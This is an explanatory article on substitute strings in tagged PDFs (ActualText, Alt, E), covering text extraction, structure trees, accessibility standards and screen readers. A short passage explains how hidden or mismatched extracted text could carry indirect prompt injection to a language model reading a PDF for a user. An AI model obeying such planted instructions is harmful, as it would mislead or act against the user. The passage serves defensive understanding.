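# ActualText and alternate text in tagged PDFs: substitute strings that software reads in place of the page

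## How a PDF separates the drawn page from its readable text

ActualText and alternate text are strings of characters that a PDF file can hold without showing them on the page. ActualText gives the characters that software should read in place of something drawn. Alternate text, stored under the key Alt, describes content that has no characters of its own, such as a photograph. A third string, E, spells out an abbreviation. Software that uses these three substitute strings reads them where a sighted person reads the page. Blind readers depend on them through screen readers, which speak a document aloud, and some programs that prepare PDFs for search engines and language models also pass them on. The format has no rule that forces a substitute string to match the page, so a string can be out of date, mistaken or planted.

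Adobe published the first description of PDF, the Portable Document Format, in 1993, and the format later became an international standard, ISO 32000. The PDF Association's *PDF Specification Archive* dates the standard for PDF 1.7 to 2008 and the two editions for PDF 2.0 to 2017 and 2020. All these versions have kept the look of a page separate from the text that software can extract from it. Substitute strings belong only to the text and don't affect how the page looks.

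### Drawing one word

A PDF page is drawn by its content stream, a list of commands that put particular shapes at particular spots. The software that made the file has already settled the paragraphs and line breaks. When it comes to text, PDF itself deals only with fonts and small-scale spacing, according to *Text and Fonts*, a chapter of an O'Reilly handbook on the format.

Suppose the word is "off", in a font that joins the two f's into a single shape, a ligature. The commands could look like this:

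```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
288 720 Td
<004F005F> Tj
ET
```

Each command follows the values it works on. BT and ET open and close a block of text. Tf picks a font and a size; F1 is an arbitrary name that the page's list of resources maps to an actual font. Td moves to a position 288 units from the left edge and 720 from the bottom, or four inches across and ten inches up, since a unit is normally 1/72 of an inch. Tj draws the string that precedes it.

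The angle brackets hold two hexadecimal numbers, 004F and 005F. These are character codes, though they need not correspond to any character set. Each code selects a glyph, a shape in the font. *Organization and Use of Fonts*, the clause of the 2008 standard that covers this step, defines a character as an abstract symbol and a glyph as a particular rendering of it. Here 004F selects the shape of an o and 005F selects the joined ff. A reader sees three letters, but the commands represent them with two codes and don't contain the text "off".

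The separation between the drawn page and its readable text is hard to see in a simple file. *Introduction to the Insides of PDF* (King, 2005) examines a one-page file that displays "Hello World", and anyone who opens that file in a text editor will find the phrase in brackets. It is legible because the font's codes happen to match the usual computer codes for English letters. In a later example, King compressed the content stream, as PDF software commonly does, and the page text became unreadable in the editor while the page on screen looked the same.

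### Turning codes back into characters

To copy "off" into an email, software has to convert the codes back into characters. It uses a separate lookup, because it can't get characters from the shapes without image recognition. *Extraction of Text Content*, another clause of the 2008 standard, lists the lookup methods in order of priority. The result is in Unicode, the worldwide numbering of characters.

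ToUnicode comes first. It is an optional table in the font that lists the character or characters each code stands for. The codes for "off" above fit a sample table in that clause, which maps 004F to the letter o and 005F to two letters, f and f. The copied text is therefore three ordinary characters, and a search for "off" finds the word. Another accurate table can map the ff ligature to the single Unicode character for the joined form, as in pypdf's *CMaps*, a documentation page for a Python library that reads PDFs. A search for two plain f's would then miss the word unless the search software treats the two forms as equal.

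A font without a ToUnicode map may still use a standard encoding, which gives each character code a glyph name. Software looks up that name in the Adobe Glyph List, a published table that maps glyph names to Unicode values. For large Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts, software can use numbered character collections in a similar way.

If none of this works, there is no way under the standard to tell what the code represents, and the software may choose. Many programs treat the raw code as a Unicode number. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) lists this step as the last level of the lookup, but it is better understood as a habit of software than as a rule. The example word would come out as "O_", because in Unicode 004F is a capital O and 005F is an underscore. When text copied from a clear PDF pastes as nonsense, a failure of this sort is probably the cause.

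The fallbacks also cause different programs to extract different text from the same file. Liu and Ming, who study PDFs as a security problem, built a font with no ToUnicode table whose glyphs had misleading names. The page showed "ABC", and software that relied on the names returned "CAB". In another file they deleted one descriptive field from a font. The page still displayed normally, but some programs read the codes for English letters two at a time and produced Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

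The ToUnicode table itself can be wrong without any visible sign on the page. Liu and Ming took a font in which code 52 draws the letter R and changed the table to map that code to A. The page still showed R, because drawing doesn't use the table, but every R drawn with that code was extracted as an A.

### Why there are two paths, and who takes the second

PDF was first used for printing. A printer needs only shapes and positions, so a font can use the serial numbers of its glyphs as character codes. These codes are convenient for the program that writes the file, but a program that extracts text can't tell from them which characters the glyphs represent. A ToUnicode map links the codes to Unicode characters without changing how the page is drawn.

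A scanned page is a picture with no character codes, so software must get its text from somewhere else. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which identifies letters in an image, often places completely transparent text over the scan so that people can search the text while viewing the picture. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* describes this practice.

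Liu and Ming therefore criticize later software for assuming that the two paths agree, which ISO 32000 never required, and do not call the separation itself a defect. This seems right. Substitute strings are meant to supply something that the stored codes do not, so requiring the readable text to match the codes would rule out useful corrections along with harmful ones.

An extractor is any software that turns a PDF into text. The oldest uses of extraction are desktop tasks such as copying to the clipboard, searching, and exporting to another file format. Screen readers and Braille displays also depend on it, and their users may have no access to the document except through the extracted text. The visible text is what a sighted person sees on the rendered page. A mismatch is a difference in meaning between the visible text and the extractor's output, such as a missing "not". A lost ligature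 doesn't usually count as a mismatch because it is a nuisance that leaves the meaning intact.

The newest extractors feed language models. When someone uploads a PDF to a chatbot, software commonly converts the file to text first, and the user ordinarily never sees that text. Liu and Ming sort the tools for this work into three classes:

- Rule-based libraries, such as pypdf, Poppler and PDFium, follow the lookup described above. Each has its own version of the fallbacks.
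- Other tools render the page, meaning that they draw it as an image, and recover the words with OCR or a model that takes images. Render and OCR, in its pure form, uses no stored text.
- Products made for language models, such as LlamaParse, often wrap a rule-based library in further processing.

A model that reads documents from strangers is at risk of indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a document that contains instructions to do something else. Liu and Ming note that someone could place such instructions in a PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page. Their own test files contained false statements instead, and they leave it to other work to determine whether a model would obey such instructions.

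### Marked content and the structure tree

An extractor needs to know the order of the characters as well as what they are, but the content stream can draw things in any order that produces the right picture. Liu and Ming made a page with six items in two columns, which a person would read across the rows as A, B, C, D, E, F. The stream drew the left column first, so extractors that followed it returned A, C, E, B, D, F. They kept every item but lost the pairing within each row. The stream also doesn't indicate that a line in large bold type is a heading.

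PDF handles both problems with a second description of the document, linked to the first. The link starts with marked content, a stretch of the content stream between a begin marker and an end marker:

```
/P << /MCID 0 >> BDC
  (the commands that draw "off")
EMC
```

BDC begins the stretch and EMC ends it, without changing how the page looks. The P is a tag that labels the stretch's role, and the double angle brackets enclose its property list, where a program can attach further information. Under the *Marked Content* clause of the 2008 standard, stretches may sit inside one another but may not cross a page boundary.

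The other end of the link is the structure tree, which outlines the document as a hierarchy of structure elements, such as a section containing a heading and some paragraphs. Most people who work with PDFs call these elements "tags", which invites confusion with the labels on marked content. The two are separate, as the PDF Association's *Marked Content Sequences* points out. Each structure element has a type and a list of children, which can be further elements or stretches of marked content. The tree refers to a stretch by its number, the MCID (marked-content identifier) in the example above.

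PDFium, the library that displays PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, includes a small test file that shows this arrangement, *tagged_marked_content.pdf*. Its single page has a phrase in each corner. The page's content stream draws "Top Left", "Bottom Left", "Bottom Right" and "Top Right" in stretches numbered 0 to 3. Four elements in the structure tree, which is stored elsewhere in the file, point to these stretches. The first element lists stretch 0 as its child, the second lists stretch 1, and so on.

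Software that starts from the page has to find the element each stretch belongs to, so the file also has a parent tree, an index from stretches to elements. The page's key, 0, leads to an array in this index, and a stretch's number gives the position of its element in the array. A number identifies a stretch only together with its page, because the numbers start again from zero in every content stream, as the PDF Association's *Document interchange*, a set of corrections to the PDF 2.0 standard, makes explicit.

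The links from the tree to the page are stored separately from the links from the page to the tree, and in this file they don't match. The third element lists both stretch 2 and stretch 3, and the fourth lists nothing, yet the index assigns stretch 3 to the fourth. A program that starts from the tree would therefore put "Top Right" in the third element, while one that starts from the page would put it in the fourth. The file still displays without any visible problem. The mismatch may be deliberate, since this is a test file.

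One element can also include content from several places. The PDF Association's *Tagged PDF Best Practice Guide* (2023) gives the example of a paragraph that starts at the foot of page 4 and continues on page 5. Each page's description contains one marked stretch, and both stretches belong to the same paragraph element, so a screen reader can treat them as one paragraph.

### What tagging adds, and where a substitute string sits

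A PDF with a structure tree counts as tagged only if it also follows a set of conventions. The tree has to use standard element types that other software will recognise, and a program that walks through it branch by branch has to get the content in logical order. The conventions also set apart the page numbers, running headers and decorative lines that come from layout. These are called artifacts, and a screen reader would normally skip them.

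*Document Interchange*, a chapter of Adobe's reference for PDF 1.7, also requires that software be able to map every character code in a tagged PDF to Unicode. The requirement is only that a mapping exist, so the font that draws R but maps its code to A would meet it for that code.

When the lookup can't give the right text, or there are no codes to look up, a substitute string can supply it. *Tagged PDF*, a section of the same Adobe reference, allows Alt, ActualText and E in two places. One is on a structure element, where the string can stand for everything under that element, whether a single symbol or a whole figure. The reference permits but does not require software to use an Alt or ActualText value there and ignore all the content beneath it.

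The other place is in the content stream itself, in the property list of marked content with the tag Span. A string there covers just the drawing commands between the markers, and it can do its work without any link to the structure tree. For the example word it would look like this:

```
/Span << /ActualText (off) >> BDC
<004F005F> Tj
EMC
```

With these markers, an extractor that supports ActualText returns "off" even if the font has no ToUnicode table. If the string in the brackets were "on", the markers would still be valid and the page would look the same.

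## ActualText: characters that replace what is drawn

Under the *Accessibility Support* clause of the 2008 standard, an ActualText value "shall be used as a replacement, not a description, for the content". It must provide text equivalent to what a person would see when viewing that content, so an ActualText of "on" over the drawn word "off" would break the standard.

The same clause gives an example of Alt. A font of ornaments draws a six-pointed star when it gets the code for the letter A, and the star's Alt is "six-point star", which describes the shape. An ActualText for the same star would instead hold the Unicode character for a six-pointed star, so someone who copied the line would paste a star rather than a description of it.

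### Characters, not words

ActualText substitutes characters, while Alt and E substitute whole words or phrases. Software must therefore assume there is no word break between two neighbouring stretches of marked content if each has an ActualText, but that there is one if each has an Alt. For example, the strings "out" and "side" are read as "outside" if they are ActualText and as "out side" if they are Alt.

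Any space between words therefore has to come from the drawn text or from the string itself. The PDF Association's corrections to PDF 2.0 add an example of this:

```
/Span << /ActualText (Missing ) >> BDC
(Missing) Tj
EMC
44 0 Td
(space) Tj
```

The page shows "Missing space", but the drawn text contains no space character. The gap comes from Td, which moves the drawing position 44 units to the right. The string in the first line is "Missing" followed by a space, so the extracted text is "Missing space" and not "Missingspace". Many extractors would otherwise guess the space from the width of the gap. The 2008 standard's clause on Tagged PDF requires writers to include the spaces that plain text would have, so that extractors don't have to guess.

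PDF 1.4 introduced ActualText, but only on structure elements. PDF 1.5 also allowed it on marked content with the tag Span. A table in the PDF Association's corrections gives PDF 1.4 for the Span use too, but the corrected clause and the 2008 standard both give 1.5. The corrections also allow ActualText on marked content with the tag Artifact. Page numbers and running headers tagged this way are outside the structure tree, so ActualText on a structure element can't apply to them. A writer can now attach it to them directly, for instance to a running header that is a picture of a name.

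An ActualText string should cover as little as possible. This advice comes from a table in Adobe's older reference, which the software company VeryPDF has copied to its website. Software uses the font of the drawn codes to work out whether text is italic or has serifs, and a substitute string has no font. One ActualText string over a whole paragraph could therefore preserve every word but lose the italics when someone converts the file to a web page. It could also hide any links or headings tagged beneath it if the software reads only the string.

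### How "Druk-" and "ker" become "Drucker"

The standard's own example replaces a single letter and a hyphen. Until the spelling reforms, the German word "Drucker", a printer, changed its spelling when it broke across two lines. The first line ended in "Druk-" and the second began with "ker". In its corrected form the code is:

```
(Dru) Tj
/Span << /ActualText (c) >> BDC
(k-) Tj
EMC
(ker) '
```

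The first command draws "Dru", and the marked stretch draws "k-". The apostrophe in the last line is a command that moves to the next line and draws "ker" there. An extractor that ignores the ActualText string gets "Druk-" and "ker", and if it drops the hyphen and joins the halves, it gets the Dutch word "Drukker". An extractor that applies the string replaces "k-" with "c" and gets "Drucker".

A soft hyphen wouldn't have been enough here. This Unicode character marks a hyphen as a product of the line break, and writers of tagged PDFs must use it for ordinary hyphenation so that software can rejoin the word. It would let software remove the hyphen but would leave a k where the c belongs. Changing the font's ToUnicode table wouldn't work either, because the table maps a code to the same text everywhere the code appears. Mapping this k to a c would turn every other k in that font into a c,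 whereas ActualText replaces the text at only one place on the page.

The example in the 2008 standard misprinted the key as "Actual Text", with a space, and so does the copy of Adobe's older text in VeryPDF's *10.8.3 Replacement Text*. A space ends a name in PDF, so software that looked for ActualText would have found nothing under that name. The PDF Association's corrections to PDF 2.0 remove the space.

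The example also shows that "equivalent to what a person would see" should be read loosely. Between "Dru" and "ker", the page shows a k and a hyphen rather than a c, but a German reader understands a c, and the string has to match the word as the reader understands it.

Japanese has a comparable case in ruby, the small phonetic characters that show how to pronounce a word. The PDF Association's *Well-Tagged PDF (WTPDF)* (2024), a specification for tagging PDF 2.0 files, gives the example of 振り仮名, pronounced ふりがな. The second character, り, is already phonetic, so typesetters normally leave it out of the small text, which then shows only ふがな. When a single ruby element covers the word, WTPDF requires an ActualText on the small text restoring the り. Without it, a program reading the small text aloud would drop a syllable.

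### Ligatures, reordered letters and missing characters

The 2008 standard mentions ligatures first among the things ActualText can replace. Ligatures in a well-made file seldom need it, because the ToUnicode table already maps them to characters, as it did for "off". ActualText helps when the table is missing, or when the same shape stands for different characters in different places.

A table that converts codes one at a time works less well for scripts that draw letters out of their spoken order. In Hindi, the syllable कि ("ki") has its vowel sign to the left of the consonant, but Unicode stores the consonant first. If a file draws the syllable from left to right, an extractor that relies on the table gets the vowel before the consonant. An ActualText around the whole syllable can give both characters in the right order. PDF also has a tag, ReversedChars, for the simpler problem of Hebrew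 or Arabic text that a file stores backwards. It only tells software to reverse each string, so it doesn't help with a syllable in which one sign has moved.

Complex scripts came up in January 2016 on an accessibility mailing list of the W3C, the organisation that develops web standards. Kirkpatrick (2016), who worked at Adobe, passed on advice from two of the company's experts on PDF and fonts. They recommended ActualText whenever substitution or reordering makes the look of text differ from its meaning. (They also ruled it out for the results of OCR, although the PDF Association's glossary now lists the correction of OCR errors among its uses.)

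Some fonts use codes from Unicode's Private Use Area, a range in which anyone can give a code their own meaning. A font designer might put a rare historical letter there. The ToUnicode lookup then works as intended but returns a code that other software can't interpret. Under WTPDF, such content should have an ActualText or an Alt, and it must have one if the file claims WTPDF's accessibility level. The replacement string can't use private codes, because other software couldn't interpret those either.

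The string can also contain characters that the font on the page doesn't have. PDFium, the PDF library in Chrome, used to check for this and ignore an ActualText if the current font had no mapping for the string's characters. The developers removed the check in the code change *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, reasoning that ActualText exists partly to record characters that no font in the file represents. Their new test replaces English words with Chinese ones in a font that lacks one of the two sets of characters.

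The developers didn't know why the check was there. One guess was that it made phishing harder by blocking copied text that deliberately differs from the page. They rejected that as a reason to keep it, since an attacker could get past the check by adding the missing mappings to a font, while legitimate files would keep losing their strings. This seems correct, because whether a font covers a string's characters has little to do with whether the string is accurate. The false "on" over "off", for example, needs only ordinary letters.

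### Words drawn as pictures

An image of a word, such as a scanned page, contains no character codes to look up. The 2008 standard mentions illuminated manuscripts and drop capitals, the oversized letters that open a chapter, because in both a picture can replace a letter in otherwise normal text.

PDF/UA-1, the ISO accessibility standard for PDF 1.7, makes these cases awkward. It requires a Figure tag on all graphics other than text, and a screen reader may announce a figure as an image. A blind reader could then hear that there is an image in the middle of a word. PDF Association's *Use of ActualText on Figure structure elements* (2026) describes a way to comply with PDF/UA-1 and still have the picture read as text. It is a short technical note with four conditions:

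- The picture has a Figure tag, because PDF/UA-1 insists on one.
- The Figure sits inside an element suited to the text, such as a heading or a paragraph.
- The Figure has an ActualText with the words or letters that the picture shows.
- The Figure has a Placement attribute with the value Inline, which marks it as part of a line of text.

The last condition is redundant in theory, because the Figure's position inside a heading already implies it, but some software responds only to the explicit attribute.

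The note gives two examples. In the first, a heading consists only of an image of the words "Cats and Dogs". The heading element contains a Figure whose ActualText is that phrase, so a screen reader should speak a heading called "Cats and Dogs". In the second, a bitmap of a decorated T is followed by the ordinary text "he beginning of a paragraph." The Figure's ActualText is "T". Because ActualText replaces characters, the letter should join the text after it to give "The beginning". If "T" were the Figure's Alt instead, it would be a separate word, followed by "he".

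A screen reader usually gets a document's content from the PDF viewer, through an accessibility interface that passes information between programs. The technical note recommends that the viewer pass on the ActualText as plain text. If the user hears about a figure instead, the note treats this as a defect for the viewer's publisher to fix, and generally not a problem in the screen reader. An ISO working group asked for the note at a meeting in Berlin in September 2025, according to PDF Association's *Two new Technical Notes addressing PDF/UA-1 implementations* (2026). The note clarifies the existing standards but doesn't change them, so a viewer can ignore its advice without breaking any rule.

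This partly conflicts with another PDF Association technique, *G2_05 Graphics representing text correctly tagged*, last updated in November 2025. In its example, lines and shapes on a page form the word "paragraph". *G2_05* puts the ActualText on a separate Span tag and warns that ActualText removes the meaning of the tag that holds it. Some software reads the string without announcing that the element was, for example, a table cell. The technique also accepts ActualText on a few other types of tag, such as paragraphs and captions, and rules it out for the rest. Figure is not on its list, yet the 2026 note depends on a Figure with ActualText. For PDF 1.7 files, the note is probably the better guide, since it is newer and addresses this conflict. For PDF 2.0 files, the conflict mostly disappears, because WTPDF lets a writer put an image that only represents text in a Span without a Figure.

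G2_05 also points out that its page would satisfy PDF/UA but fail the W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which have a rule against images of text. ActualText gives software the right characters, but readers who need larger letters or different colours still see an image.

### LaTeX in an almost invisible space

ActualText can also hold a string that, unlike those described so far, does not resemble the page. In *PDF/A-3u as an archival format for Accessible mathematics*, Moore (2014) used it to store the source code of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which many mathematicians write their papers. Moore reports anecdotally that students with visual impairments much prefer LaTeX source to other forms of mathematics. The source is compact enough to read and reread on a Braille device, which is hard to do with audio. He also gives an anecdotal cost of around £10,000 for recreating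 every formula in a finished textbook.

One of his formulas is k ∈ ℝ, which means that k is a real number. The page draws it with three codes from three fonts. These are the codes for a k, a 2 and an R, because the font with the "element of" sign happens to keep it where other fonts keep the digit 2. Software that took the codes at face value would return "k2R". Moore therefore puts each symbol in its own marked stretch with two strings:

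| Code drawn | Symbol on the page | ActualText | Alt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | italic k | the Unicode mathematical italic k | k |
| 2 | ∈ | ∈ | as element of |
| R | ℝ | ℝ | real numbers |

Copying the formula gives the three symbols from the ActualText. For reading aloud, Adobe's software provided text from the Alt strings, which a listener can follow.

Moore also adds what he calls "fake spaces" just before and after the formula. Each is a real space character, but only one point high and with almost no width, so it doesn't disturb the layout and readers are unlikely to notice it. The ActualText of the first space contains the LaTeX source, `k \in \RR`, between two lines that label its start and end. The second space has a closing label. Selecting the formula with the mouse almost always selects the spaces too, so the pasted text contains the source followed by the symbols. Someone using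 a screen reader can listen to the source or skip it by searching for the closing label. The method requires software that applies ActualText, but it doesn't require a structure tree.

This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the rule, because the content under the string is a blank space, and the only text equivalent to that is another blank space. Moore nevertheless presents the method as fully compatible with the international standards, and he thanks members of the ISO committee for their encouragement. The best defence is that the string has the same meaning as the formula next to it, though in a notation that appears nowhere on the page. This defence requires a looser sense of "equivalent" than the "Drucker" example does, but it serves a good purpose.

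This limits what an automatic check can do. A program that compared each string with the shapes beneath it would flag every formula in Moore's document, and would flag an instruction hidden on a tiny space for the same reason. To tell the two apart, a person or a program has to consider what the string means.

LaTeX users can make such strings for ordinary words as well. A package on CTAN, an online archive of LaTeX software, has a command called `\repltext` that takes two pieces of text, draws the second, and writes the first into an ActualText around it. The package's author notes in the documentation that Adobe Acrobat seemed to need some real text between the markers, not just graphics, but wasn't sure whether this came from Acrobat or from the PDF specification. Moore's spaces would meet that condition because they are characters, but a drawing of a word might not.

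### Does software have to apply it?

The experts Kirkpatrick consulted said that the standard is clear about text extraction and that any software that doesn't respect ActualText violates it. Cunningham (2016) quotes a narrower claim by Duff Johnson from the same discussion, that nobody can say software supports tagged PDF if it can't process ActualText. Cunningham had copied text from a test file and got the characters of the drawn glyphs instead of the ActualText, so at least one program did not behave as the experts said it should.

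ISO standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. The case that software must use ActualText rests on the phrase that it "shall be used as a replacement". This wording is ambiguous because it leaves out who must use the string. It could require software to substitute the string, or it could require people to put a replacement in the string rather than a description.

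The history of the wording supports the limit. In VeryPDF's copy of Adobe's older reference, the value "is not a description but a replacement for the content", which defines ActualText but doesn't require anyone to apply it. Adobe's *ISO Draft of the PDF 1.7 Reference* (2007) explains that Adobe's staff then edited the reference in spring 2007 to fit ISO's drafting rules. PDF Association's *PDF 1.7* describes the published standard as technically identical to Adobe's document. If so, the new "shall" can't have created a requirement that the old text lacked.

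Other parts of the standard are permissive. Under a note in the clause on Tagged PDF, some reading software "may choose" to read a string and skip the content beneath it. Another note gives the purpose of tagged PDF as "not to prescribe what the conforming reader should do" but to supply enough information for a sensible choice. The main text of the same clause is no stricter. This matters because a defender of the Adobe position could fairly object that notes in an ISO standard only explain, and can't cancel a requirement made elsewhere. The main text allows software to find words by going through the characters in order, "perhaps augmented by replacement text". *Extraction of Text Content*, the clause the experts relied on, likewise presents its lookup methods as ones that software "can use".

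The standard most plausibly means that software may ignore ActualText, but if it uses the string, it must treat it as a substitution of characters, with no extra word breaks. The advice from Adobe's experts is good for anyone writing a screen reader, but it overstates what the standard requires.

PDF 2.0 doesn't appear to have placed a new requirement on software. The PDF Association's corrections to the clause on replacement text add the use of ActualText on artifacts and repair the examples, but they add no such requirement either. The association's glossary describes ActualText in PDF 2.0 as "simply additional information" that leaves the meaning of the tag intact, so a heading with ActualText should remain a heading. However, according to the glossary, assistive technology can ignore the tag and present only the string.

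The requirements on files are much firmer. WTPDF requires ActualText wherever the normal lookup would give the wrong characters, and wherever people are meant to read something as text but the page has no text commands for it, such as a word made of lines and curves. WTPDF doesn't "mandate or restrict processing of the document in any manner", so these rules apply to whoever makes the file and not to the software that reads it.

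Any file that meets WTPDF's accessibility level also meets PDF/UA-2, the ISO accessibility standard for PDF 2.0, so PDF/UA-2 can't require more ActualText than WTPDF does at that level. Even if a file claims conformance to both standards and has a correct string everywhere one is needed, a program that doesn't read ActualText will still return "Drukker".

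## Alt: descriptions of pictures, formulas and links

Alt describes content such as photographs and maps, which have no words for ActualText to restore, so an accurate Alt may share no words with the page. A chart might print only the names of the months, and its Alt could be "Rainfall peaked in April and almost stopped by August", even if that sentence appears nowhere on the page.

The choice between ActualText and Alt depends on how a person perceives the content, regardless of how the file stores it. The PDF Association's best-practice guide gives the example of ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters. An extractor can look up every character, but the result is a jumble of slashes and brackets, so the picture needs an Alt. By contrast, people read an image of a word as text, so the guide advises against giving it an Alt.

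Alt nearly always belongs on a structure element. According to the guide, there are few good uses, if any, for Alt on marked content. Moore's formulas are probably one such use, since they attach a spoken phrase such as "as element of" to a single symbol.

A screen reader also needs to know a description's language to pronounce it. A Lang entry beside the Alt sets one language for both the description and the content it describes. PDF has an invisible code that goes inside the string to mark a change of language partway through, such as a French title in an English description. According to the guide, no PDF software supported that code in 2023. WTPDF, published a year later, requires it, so a screen reader may still pronounce the French title as English in a file that follows the rule.

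### E, and the strings on annotations and form fields

The third substitute string, E, gives the full form of an abbreviation. In the guide's example, a Span around the letters "PDF" has the E value "Portable Document Format". PDF/UA-1 doesn't require E. The guide favors printing the full form near the abbreviation, where everyone can read it. It also recommends that PDF viewers indicate when an expansion exists and let the user decide whether to hear it.

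Links, comments and stamps are annotations, which a PDF stores separately from the page's drawing commands. Their descriptions go in an entry called Contents. For a sticky note, Contents holds the text of the note. For a freehand drawing, it holds a description, such as WTPDF's example of "the signature of John Doe" for a handwritten signature.

Form fields have an entry called TU. It holds a readable name that software can use instead of the field's internal one, and a viewer typically presents it when the user moves to the field. One TU may not be enough for a group of buttons. WTPDF compares two cases:

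- A set of buttons for choosing an ice-cream flavour has the labels "Vanilla", "Strawberry" and "Chocolate". Together with a TU for the whole group, these labels explain each button.
- A survey puts its buttons in a table under the headings "Agree" and "Disagree". Each button gets its meaning from its position in the table, so each needs a Contents entry as well.

An annotation can have two descriptions, one in its own Contents and one in the Alt of the structure element around it. The guide, which covers PDF 1.7, advises against putting the same description in both, because some software will read it out twice. WTPDF requires the two to be identical if both are present. This prevents contradictions but not repetition, so one description is better wherever the rules allow it.

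### When PDF/UA requires a description

PDF/UA-1 requires a picture with a Figure tag to have an Alt, or an ActualText if it is a picture of words. Decorative pictures need neither, because the author can mark them as artifacts. For PDF 2.0 files, WTPDF's accessibility level also requires every Figure to have at least one of the two strings.

PDF/UA-1 requires an Alt on every Formula element, even one as simple as "2 + 2 = 4" in ordinary characters. For mathematics, WTPDF instead requires MathML, a markup language that records how the parts of a formula fit together. In the cube root of x, it marks the 3 as a number, the x as a variable and the whole expression as a root. Chemical and other non-mathematical formulas still need an Alt or an ActualText at WTPDF's accessibility level.

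This is an improvement because an Alt allows only one way of speaking the formula. "X squared plus one over two" could mean that the whole sum is divided by two, or only the one. A careful author can reword the description to make this clear, but the listener still gets one long sentence. With MathML, software can move through a long formula part by part, convert it to mathematical Braille, or speak it in the listener's preferred style.

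PDF/UA-1 requires a Contents entry on every link annotation, but the best-practice guide reports that many common tools give authors no easy way to edit it and that much assistive technology doesn't process it. A typical workaround is to copy the Alt from the link's structure element into Contents automatically. The file then meets the requirement, but users whose software ignores Contents don't benefit. WTPDF recommends Contents rather than requiring it, and suggests using it where the visible text is uninformative, such as "click here".

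All these rules cover only whether a description exists, so whether it is true or useful has to be checked separately.

### Descriptions with readable text beneath them

Pictures often contain text, such as place names on a map or labels on a chart, and in many files this text is stored as real characters with working codes. If the picture also has an Alt, software may read the Alt and skip everything beneath it. The PDF Association's corrections to PDF 2.0 similarly allow software to treat formulas as fixed visual objects when it converts a page for another use.

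Programs handle the text inside illustrations differently. When Prokopetz used Prince, a program that converts web pages to PDF, it tagged the words in one of his illustrations as readable text. According to a thread on Prince's user forum, having such words read aloud is a common problem with Read Out Loud, the speech feature in Adobe Acrobat, but full screen readers shouldn't have it. Prokopetz didn't consider the behavior a bug, since in other documents people would want to hear the words inside an illustration.

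The best-practice guide says it is appropriate to describe both a whole illustration and its parts, such as a map and each of the states on it. But University of South Alabama's *PDF Alternative Text*, a help page for people who prepare documents, warns that screen readers do not read the Alt of nested elements, as would be expected if they use the outer description and skip the rest. An author who describes each state separately should therefore also include anything essential in the description of the whole map.

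Unlike the Alt, a caption is ordinary text that accompanies the picture. The guide recommends that software present both the caption and the Alt, so the Alt doesn't need to repeat the caption.

An element can have both an Alt and an ActualText. According to the guide, both must be available to the user, but it doesn't explain how. A screen reader could speak one after the other, or speak the ActualText and offer the Alt on request. Rayius (2023), in *Bridging PDF and Web Accessibility*, reported that a PDF Association working group still had to settle what assistive technology should do in this case. The group started in July 2022 because users of assistive technology were getting inconsistent results from PDFs on different platforms. It matches each PDF tag to its nearest equivalent on the web, where results are more consistent. That won't settle this question, because HTML has no equivalent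 of ActualText.

### How a description gets into the file

Most descriptions start in the program where the author writes the document. a11ybot's *PDF Image Alternatives*, a guide for document authors, gives the steps for Microsoft Word and Adobe InDesign. In Word, the author right-clicks a picture and chooses Edit Alt Text, or marks the picture as decorative so that the export turns it into an artifact. In InDesign, the author types the description in the picture's export options or has InDesign take it from the picture's metadata. When either program exports a tagged PDF, the description becomes the Alt of a Figure element. In LaTeX, the command that inserts a picture accepts a description as an option, and the tagging code writes it into the file if the author has turned tagging on.

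Authors can also add or change an Alt in Adobe Acrobat after export. The a11ybot guide calls this rework, because the next export from Word or InDesign will replace the corrected PDF with one that has the old description. An Alt can also easily become outdated if someone updates a chart in Word but not its description. The new PDF then shows one set of figures while its Alt describes another.

W3C's *Technique PDF13* shows the result for a link to a newspaper's technology page. In shortened form, the structure element is:

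```
<< /S /Link
   /Alt (Boston Globe technology page)
   /K [ 1 << /Type /OBJR /Obj 27 0 R >> ]
>>
```

S gives the element's type and K lists its children. The first child, 1, is the number of the marked stretch of page content that draws the link's visible text. The second child, of type OBJR, refers to the link annotation, the object that makes the area clickable. With the Alt entry, a screen reader can speak "Boston Globe technology page" instead of the web address.

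Export software can attach a description to the wrong element. In a 2024 Prince forum thread, *Tagged PDF*, a user had given a link a description, but Prince attached it to the text inside the link instead of the Link element, so an accessibility checker failed the file. The developers changed the tagging in a build dated 26 June 2024, and Prince now attaches the description to the Link element.

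### Descriptions written by software

Many PDFs have no descriptions, and software can now write them. iTagPDF, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, generates the accessibility information a PDF lacks. According to Mowar, Steinfeld and Bigham, in *iTagPDF*, the system finds and labels the regions of each page, works out their reading order, and then adds row and column structure to tables and alternate text to figures and formulas.

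A generated description is often much better than none, because a screen reader that reaches a Figure without an Alt may announce only "Figure". But a picture alone often doesn't show why the author used it. A program could accurately describe a chart as "a line graph with two lines, one rising and one falling" and miss the author's point, that the lines crossed in the year a law changed. The program might work this out if it also reads the surrounding paragraphs.

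Alt is a plain text string with no companion entry for its source. A screen reader or extractor can't distinguish, from Alt alone, a description that someone checked from one that a program guessed. A tool that generates descriptions could record their source elsewhere in the file, but other software would have to be written to look for it there.

### How a description comes out

When a screen reader reads a PDF aloud, the PDF viewer finds the Alt in the structure tree and passes it to the screen reader, usually with the information that it belongs to a picture. PowerMapper's *PDF1 Image with alt text Screen reader compatibility* records what screen readers with default settings spoke for an image whose Alt was "This is alt text". In four versions of iOS on the iPhone, Apple's VoiceOver spoke the description followed by the word "image".

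A structure-aware extractor also starts from the tree. The PDF Association's *Deriving HTML from PDF* (2019) sets out a standard procedure for turning a tagged PDF into a web page, intended partly for search engines and AI systems. The software works down from the root, converting each element to a matching HTML element before handling its children. If the file uses its own name for an element type, the software first follows the file's list of equivalents. In one example, "InlineShape" leads to "Shape" and then to "Figure", which becomes an HTML image. The software also records the original types in extra attributes so that later programs can identify them.

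HTML images have an alt attribute, which is the natural place for the description. JPedal, a Java PDF library, uses it. IDRsolutions' *Extract Content as JSON, HTML, XML and more*, which documents this feature, includes sample HTML with alt attributes on its image elements. The sample is a conversion of WTPDF, so it dates from 2024 or later.

| Software | Version or date | What comes out | Source |
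|---|---|---|---|
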